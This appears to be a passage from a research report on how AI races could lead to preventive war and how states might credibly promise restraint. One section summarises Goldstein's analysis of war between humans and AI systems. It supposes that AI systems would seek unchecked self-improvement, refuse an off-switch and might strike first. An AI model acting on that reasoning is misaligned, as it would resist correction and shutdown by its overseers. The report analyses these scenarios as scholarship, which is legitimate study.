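This makes it unclear whether better information would help. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how much powerful AI could change the world might make a preventive attack more likely. But Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage objects that racing leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

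Kreps's argument applies to wars caused by miscalculation. But if B already fears domination, learning that A is definitely ahead could turn a vague worry into a reason to attack. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, uncertainty about a rival's growth made waiting more attractive.

### Would an attack work, and would anyone risk it?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage rivals that come close to dominance. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state might secretly interfere with the training of a rival's AI or physically damage its data centres. They hope the threat would deter anyone from trying to dominate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea compelling but prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

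The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent if states can hide their progress, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. It also fails if sabotage does not work, and Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI project. An attack that only delayed the project might have to be repeated, with a new risk of retaliation each time. But Mueller notes that the victim may be unable to prove who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage, so the threat of retaliation may not deter the attacker.

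Katzke and Futerman explain why even a nuclear rival might risk an attack. A full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as domination, but the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive as this report uses the term.

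They also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) about a race to superintelligence. Players who fell behind regularly went to war. Like Payne's simulations, the game shows how players reason in a particular scenario, not how often governments would attack. It also assumes that transformative AI is within reach, which real leaders may doubt.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, reach a more reassuring conclusion in their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war might arise and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues, citing the paper, give one reason to agree. They note that the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either starting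 a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

Burdette and Demelash think war is relatively more likely if a state already has a monopoly on human-level AI and wants to keep it. This may be because such a state would know what the technology was worth and might already be using it to make an attack safer. The leader would then be the side that expects to decline, because its rival is about to catch up. A promise by the leader not to exploit its advantage would not remove its motive to attack, so the promise would have to come from the follower.

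Rendall and colleagues are less confident that states would hold back. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the stakes of a dispute that could already lead to war.

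The probability of sabotage depends on several judgements. Suppose B has 0.7 per period now and would have 0.2 if A gained a decisive strategic advantage and exploited it, a loss of 0.5. B thinks A's project has a 60% chance of producing the advantage, that A would certainly exploit it, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Sabotage would therefore reduce B's expected loss by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 per period. If B expects to lose 0.1 from retaliation, it attacks.

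Halving any one of these probabilities reduces the benefit to 0.075 and makes B hold back. A probability could fall if B learned that the project was less advanced than it feared, if A protected its data centres better, or if A persuaded B that it might keep a promise of restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that merely raising rivals' confidence that they would not be trampled might keep them from going to war. It also notes that writers differ dramatically about how likely preventive war is, which is unsurprising because the answer depends on multiplying several quantities that nobody can measure.

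### Which fears a promise could remove

These scenarios involve several different fears, and only some of them are commitment problems.

| Fear | Main cause | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will use its AI lead to dominate others | Commitment | A promise that still holds once the rival is far ahead |
| A follower will catch up and end the leader's monopoly | Commitment | A binding limit on the follower's AI |
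| A rival may be further ahead than it seems | Information | Verification of its capabilities |
| Each side expects to win a war | Information | Better evidence about relative strength |
| A rival will strike first in a crisis | Commitment, often made worse by poor information | Forces that can survive an attack, or a binding promise not to strike |
| A rival will lose control of its AI | Neither | Proof that the AI is safe, or a binding limit on building it |

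Rendall and colleagues note that analysts can count missiles but cannot precisely measure AI capabilities, and that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces. These information problems could lead both sides to overestimate their chances, and better promises would not correct that.

A state might also attack because it fears that a rival will lose control of its AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that leaders who understood the danger would probably accept limited military action against rogue projects. The treaty would openly allow such action as a last resort, partly to strengthen deterrence. If B fears an accident, even a binding promise by A to use its AI peacefully would not reassure B, because A may be unable to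 keep the AI from acting on its own.

Katzke and Futerman argue that, given all these dangers, each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it were confident that others would refrain too. They call this a trust dilemma, in contrast to a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side would still gain by cheating. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to refrain.

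In another example, the United States needs much more confidence that China will hold back. It believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. So it goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too. How much verification an agreement needs therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. If a government thought it could win safely and gain more than it would from mutual restraint, the trust dilemma would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agreement would need enforcement as well as verification.

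States can also make a promise less necessary by preparing to survive a rival's AI lead, because a state that expects to survive it has less reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes.

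### War between humans and AI systems

The same theory applies if one of the parties is an AI system. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans, because much weaker systems would be little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain with people. The AI systems could cooperate through online voting and shared funds, or fight as one side in a civil war, without a government of their own.

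In this conflict, the AI systems are the rising side. Goldstein expects them to grow stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power and as AI systems help improve their successors. Humanity cannot trust an agreement that the AI systems will later be strong enough to break, so it has a motive for preventive war. The AI systems may foresee this and attack first.

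Neither side can easily solve the problem by promising restraint, because the things they would bargain over are sources of power. AI systems would probably want the right to improve themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any goal, but granting it would make them stronger relative to humans. Humans would want an off-switch, but an AI system that accepted one would depend on humans never using it, and would have no way to punish them if they did. Each concession weakens the side that makes it, just as giving Stalin the islands he wanted would have weakened Finland.

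Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to self-improve would shift power somewhat. This may be too pessimistic. In Fearon's later work, rational sides can often avoid war if power shifts in small steps. Humans might allow small, monitored improvements in return for continued cooperation. Sudden jumps in ability would defeat this arrangement, which is why Goldstein considers them among the most dangerous power shifts. He proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would limit the shift in power.

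Information problems would make bargaining harder still. Benchmark scores do not show how likely an AI system is to win a war, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always obey, and those people would see no need to bargain.

Even if war began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on obvious limits, such as stopping at a coastline or not attacking civilians. AI systems may have no territory,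 cities or civilians, so the two sides might not recognise the same limits.

Goldstein's argument that power will shift depends on treating humanity and AI as two separate camps. If people kept control of other AI systems that improved just as quickly, the balance of power might change much less. And if AI improves as fast as he fears, it may not remain near human strength for long, leaving little time to negotiate a settlement.

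## Policy and engineering studies: how a state could bind itself not to exploit an AI lead

A state that expects a long lead in AI has good reason to reassure its rivals, because a rival that feels safe is less likely to attack before the lead arrives. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could provide this reassurance. Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would develop powerful AI but would not use it to threaten the survival of other states, even if it easily could. They argue that governments should compare restraint with other strategies, such as keeping AI capabilities balanced between states or not building superintelligence at all, but they do not claim that it is the best way to prevent war.

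Most of the proposed measures would bind the government, although private companies build the most advanced AI. Rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, as a sign of American state power. A promise of restraint therefore has to cover both the AI the government builds and the AI it could obtain from companies.

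### Costs that prove nothing

States often try to show their intentions through costly actions. Mobilising troops in a crisis is expensive, so it gives rivals some evidence that a state is willing to fight. Patell and Guest ask whether a state could show restraint in the same way, using four kinds of cost that Kai Quek distinguished in 2021.

| Kind of cost | Example | If A keeps its promise | If A breaks its promise |
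|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Building a military base abroad | A pays | A pays |
| Installment cost | Maintaining the base in later years | A pays | A pays |
| Tied hands | Losing a reputation for honesty | A pays nothing | A pays |
| Reducible cost | Depositing assets with a third party | A pays at first and later recovers the cost | A pays |

In their model, A is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses how costly a signal to send, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

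B cannot learn from sunk or installment costs which kind of state it faces. Suppose that in the running example AI would later let A win a war with certainty and at no cost. War now is worth 0.24 per period to A, and a settlement that B would accept leaves A with 0.44. A restrained A would therefore give up as much as 0.20 per period to avoid war now. An aggressive A would give up as much as 0.76, because it expects to take everything once it is strong, so it would match any spending a restrained A would accept. Spending can signal restraint only if a restrained state gains more from being believed than an aggressive one does, and here it gains less.

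This conclusion assumes that both kinds of state would lose equally from a war. A restrained government that feared war more than an aggressive one did might be willing to outspend it, but in the example its loss from war would have to exceed the aggressive government's by more than 0.56 per period, which is all of B's share.

### How large a penalty has to be

If the penalty applies only when A breaks its promise, B still can't tell which kind of state it faces, since both kinds would accept the penalty to avoid a war. But if the penalty is large enough to deter even an aggressive A, B doesn't need to know. In Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of state accept the penalty and keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from exploiting its advantage.

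In the original example, A could later secure 0.56 by fighting and had promised to accept 0.44, so a penalty of 0.12 per period was enough. If AI lets A win with certainty and at no cost, A can take the whole flow of benefits, and the penalty must be at least 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. It no longer matters which side makes the offers, because B has nothing left to bargain with.

A penalty of 0.56 is also more than A's entire share under the agreement, which is 0.44. If A forfeited that share and took everything else, it would have 0.56, so it would still gain by breaking the promise. The rest of the penalty would have to come from something outside the dispute. That may be possible if the two states are arguing over one territory, but if A could take over B completely, there may not be much left outside the dispute.

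The most familiar penalty, a damaged reputation, looks too small. A president who promises in public to respect other states' sovereignty risks the anger of voters and foreign governments if he breaks his word. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, which a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States might rather outgrow its rivals peacefully than rule them as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

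They also describe a problem they call type shift, in which a government's intentions change. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become less restrained as domination comes within reach. They argue that this can undermine even a promise backed by a penalty. In their model, however, a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government works whoever is in office. Changing intentions matter when the penalty is too small, or when later leaders value domination more than the people who set the penalty assumed.

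### What uncertainty does to the problem

All this assumes B is sure A will gain the advantage. Patell and Guest think a real rival would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other states' independence. A rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would need to last only until then.

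An example shows how much this could help. Suppose A offers B a settlement worth 0.66 per period, but B would get nothing if A later dominated it. Attacking now is worth 0.56 to B, so a patient B should accept the settlement if it thinks the chance of domination is below about 15%. In the earlier example, where B still got 0.44 after a broken promise, the threshold was about 45%. B is therefore much harder to reassure when it could lose everything.

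If B puts each of the three doubtful steps at 60%, the chance of domination is 21.6%, and B attacks. If measures of restraint lowered only the last step, the chance that A would use its advantage, to 40%, the total would fall to 14.4% and B would wait. A promise that is far from certain can therefore prevent a war if B is already close to undecided. It would not help much if B were sure of the first two steps, because B would then need to be at least 85% confident in A's restraint to wait.

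### Laws and institutions

Some of Patell and Guest's measures need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, or give Congress more control over a first strike, which they define as a surprise attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Requiring the president to consult Congress would give someone a chance to object, and a president who ignored the objection would suffer more political damage.

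Existing law leaves large gaps. Presidents have ordered limited attacks without prior approval, and government lawyers argued in 2011 that the air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", which the law would have required the president to end within 60 days. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation, which Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within a day. A president can also order a covert operation and tell only eight congressional leaders.

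Closing these gaps would make a surprise attack harder to order, but would not stop a Congress that favoured it. New rules could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for secret weapons developed with AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

Diplomatic assurances are weaker still, because a state gives up nothing by making them. But a state can use regular talks to learn whether a rival finds the other measures credible and whether intentions seem to be changing.

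### Rules inside AI systems and chips

A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of exploiting the advantage altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If it worked and rivals knew that, the size of the temptation to exploit the advantage would not matter. A state could guarantee either that its AI systems lack the capabilities needed for domination, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even if the government told them to.

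One proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Even a rule that is easy to remove would signal something about American intentions, particularly if changing it required a public process. Such a rule would work much less well as a guarantee, because developers cannot yet reliably train a system to follow its specification. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

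Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed a similar idea in 2025, treaty-following AI, which would follow agreements such as the UN Charter instead of a developer's document. The main additional difficulty is interpreting those agreements. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as helping to defend another nation, and that a government could justify much larger attacks in the same way. A treaty-following system would have to judge such arguments, and its judgement would depend on how its developers had trained it to read the treaty.

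Limits built into chips would not depend on a model refusing dangerous requests. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are proposed devices that would control what a chip can do, so that a state could use its chips to build generally capable AI but not AI with certain dangerous abilities. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues estimated that the technology might take several years to develop. Such limits might also fail to prevent new weapons, because an AI system that cannot design weapons may still make discoveries in physics or biology that human engineers can turn into weapons. Preventing this could mean giving up much of the research that makes powerful AI valuable.

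Guarantees of both kinds also have to survive the next generation of AI. If today's system helps build its successor, it would have to refuse to build one without the same rules, and the successor would have to do the same. This would be very hard to engineer. It would also conflict with the common safety precaution of making sure that people can correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

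### Assets and weapons beyond the state's control

A state could also put something valuable in escrow and lose it if it broke its promise. One difficulty is that if the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips instead of money. The chips would stay permanently in another country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them.

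If leaders value next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, a single deposit equivalent to the penalty of 0.56 per year would have to be worth about 11 years of everything the two sides are disputing. Even a deposit that large could become trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

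The most serious weakness is that a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take its chips back from the host. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack, so the United States would have to overcome its victim and the host at the same time. That is harder than overcoming one of them, but perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive advantage.

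A state could also build weapons that can only defend, an idea Eric Drexler described in 1986 under the name "active shields". Such a weapon would sense its surroundings and fire only in response to an attack. The locks that stop anyone from launching nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, though they restrain individual officers and not the state itself.

Rivals would have to confirm that the weapons were shields, that they made up a large enough part of the arsenal, and that no unrestricted replacements existed. The main weakness is that the weapon must detect on its own whether an attack is under way. Its owner could fake an attack to release it, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. Each side would also have a reason to argue for criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler rule, such as requiring a missile to disable itself on entering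 a rival's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the missile only has to detect its own location. But it would prevent the owner from retaliating against that rival.

An automatic forfeiture device would shut down or destroy some of its owner's key assets if the owner struck first, whereas the shield would unlock weapons when an enemy attacks. A simple version would cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. Any party could report serious violations to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

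An enemy could try to trigger the device with false evidence, and an owner with more to lose would want greater certainty that this was impossible. Allowing someone to cancel the punishment would protect against false alarms, but a dominant state might then force them to cancel it. The owner could also build new weapons or AI systems outside the device's reach.

Patell and Guest present these last three mechanisms as speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would currently agree to give up so much control. In the bargaining model, though, a state would benefit from giving up control if the alternative were a preventive war. A government that thinks the risk of such a war is small, as Burdette and Demelash do, has much less reason to do so.

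### What inspectors could establish

Nearly all these measures fail if a rival can't check them. Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 study of international AI agreements by Baker and colleagues, divide this checking into two tasks. Inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they know about could not or would not help dominate other states, and that no other highly capable systems exist.

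The cryptographic and hardware tools described earlier could do part of the first task by showing that a known model has not changed since an inspection. Predicting what the model would do in an untested situation is much harder, especially since a leading state will not want inspectors to learn how its best systems work.

The second task may be more intrusive. A hidden data centre could train a system without any of the agreed limits, so inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. In another 2025 study, Harack and colleagues also emphasise how hard it is to verify a negative claim about AI. A search that finds no forbidden system still leaves some doubt about whether one exists.

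Commitment mechanisms differ in how easy they are to check. Inspectors can easily count chips in a foreign warehouse. To verify a rule built into a model, they have to predict how the model will behave. A guarantee about a whole country's AI also requires them to rule out secret projects. Guarantees that would remove the temptation to exploit a lead are therefore the hardest to verify, and the mechanisms that are easiest to check are mostly penalties, which have to be very large.

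### AI as an enforcer between states

Someone also has to hold the deposit or decide whether A has broken its promise. Separate states have sometimes created an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government and, to a lesser extent, as the members of the European Union have. But rival great powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to bind them. Powerful AI might be able to hold the deposit or judge whether A has kept its promise.

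An AI enforcer between states would resemble the jointly built successor that Clifton describes for rival AI systems. Each side's AI systems would first negotiate a settlement, then set up the enforcer and give it control of weapons or other assets, perhaps starting with a few and adding more as confidence grew. Political leaders would not have to follow every detail of the negotiation if they trusted the systems conducting it. By then, they might already depend on those systems to run their armed forces and economies.

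An enforcer that controlled both sides' weapons would make the penalty of 0.56 unnecessary, and a change of government would not matter either. Both sides could also stop paying for deterrence.

An obvious objection is that the enforcer would be hard to verify. One side might secretly sabotage it, and any tool for inspecting it would need checking too. Each side needs only enough confidence to prefer the settlement to war, but in the illustration above B would need to be about 85% confident. More capable AI might provide that confidence, but today's methods of predicting a model's behaviour are not close to doing so.

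The second objection is that power could shift before states have a reliable way to bind themselves, as could also happen with commitments between AI systems. Rising stakes would press both sides to negotiate while they still could, but would also make attacking more tempting, because a state that expects to lose everything has little reason to wait for slow talks. The proposal therefore depends on states getting better at making and checking agreements faster than the balance of power shifts, and there is no strong evidence yet that they will.

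The enforcer might also make an unjust settlement permanent, because the terms would reflect the balance of power when the parties signed. In the running example, A would receive between 0.24 and 0.44 of the benefits if both sides signed now. If they signed after AI had made A invincible, B would have to accept almost nothing. B therefore has a reason to sign soon, while A has a reason to delay unless it fears that B will attack in the meantime.

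Ordinary citizens could do badly even if the states divided power fairly. If the AI systems obeyed individual leaders, the leaders could agree to share power among themselves at everyone else's expense, and no later revolt or election could undo the bargain. Patell and Guest also worry that AI systems which pass their rules on to their successors could preserve malicious principles just as well as respect for sovereignty. A time limit or a procedure for amending the settlement would reduce this danger, but either would also give a rising state a way out of its promise.

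### What companies and governments promised in 2026

The promises companies and governments made in 2026 were much weaker than any of these mechanisms. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge from its safety policy in February. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the pledge, and it would have become harder to keep as competitors advanced. A pledge to pause only if competitors also paused would have been easier to keep, but it would have required a way to check whether they had.

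In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in its work, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could give outsiders better information about what the companies are building, but it does not bind either company to act on what the evaluators find.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the document as a single page and voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The accord allows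 for governments to turn the measures into law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration met again on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January.

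These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord still relies on reputation to punish one that has not. The accord also addresses a different fear from the one behind preventive war. Its controls should stop a model from behaving in ways its developer did not intend, such as breaking into other computer systems, which might reassure a rival that worries about an American company losing control of its AI. But they do not limit what the American government could do with an AI that works as intended.

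At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the dialogue was partly meant to prevent misunderstandings.

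An incident channel could reduce the private information problem. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick message might stop China from treating the intrusion as an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel's scope and operation remained unclear after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

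These arrangements do not commit the leading state to restraint. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. From China's point of view, the United States was offering to talk about accidents while trying to preserve the advantage China has reason to fear.

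After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice.

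Even if both sides kept this promise, a human leader could still order an attack with AI-designed weapons, so the promise would do little to reassure a rival that fears domination. It could make accidental war less likely, and it would rule out the fully automated threats that Hammond and colleagues warn about. But it also seems to rule out an AI enforcer that could use force without human approval. If the enforcer needed a leader's approval, a leader who wanted to break the settlement could refuse. Automatic forfeiture would be easier to reconcile with the promise, since cutting the power to a state's own data centres is not a military operation.
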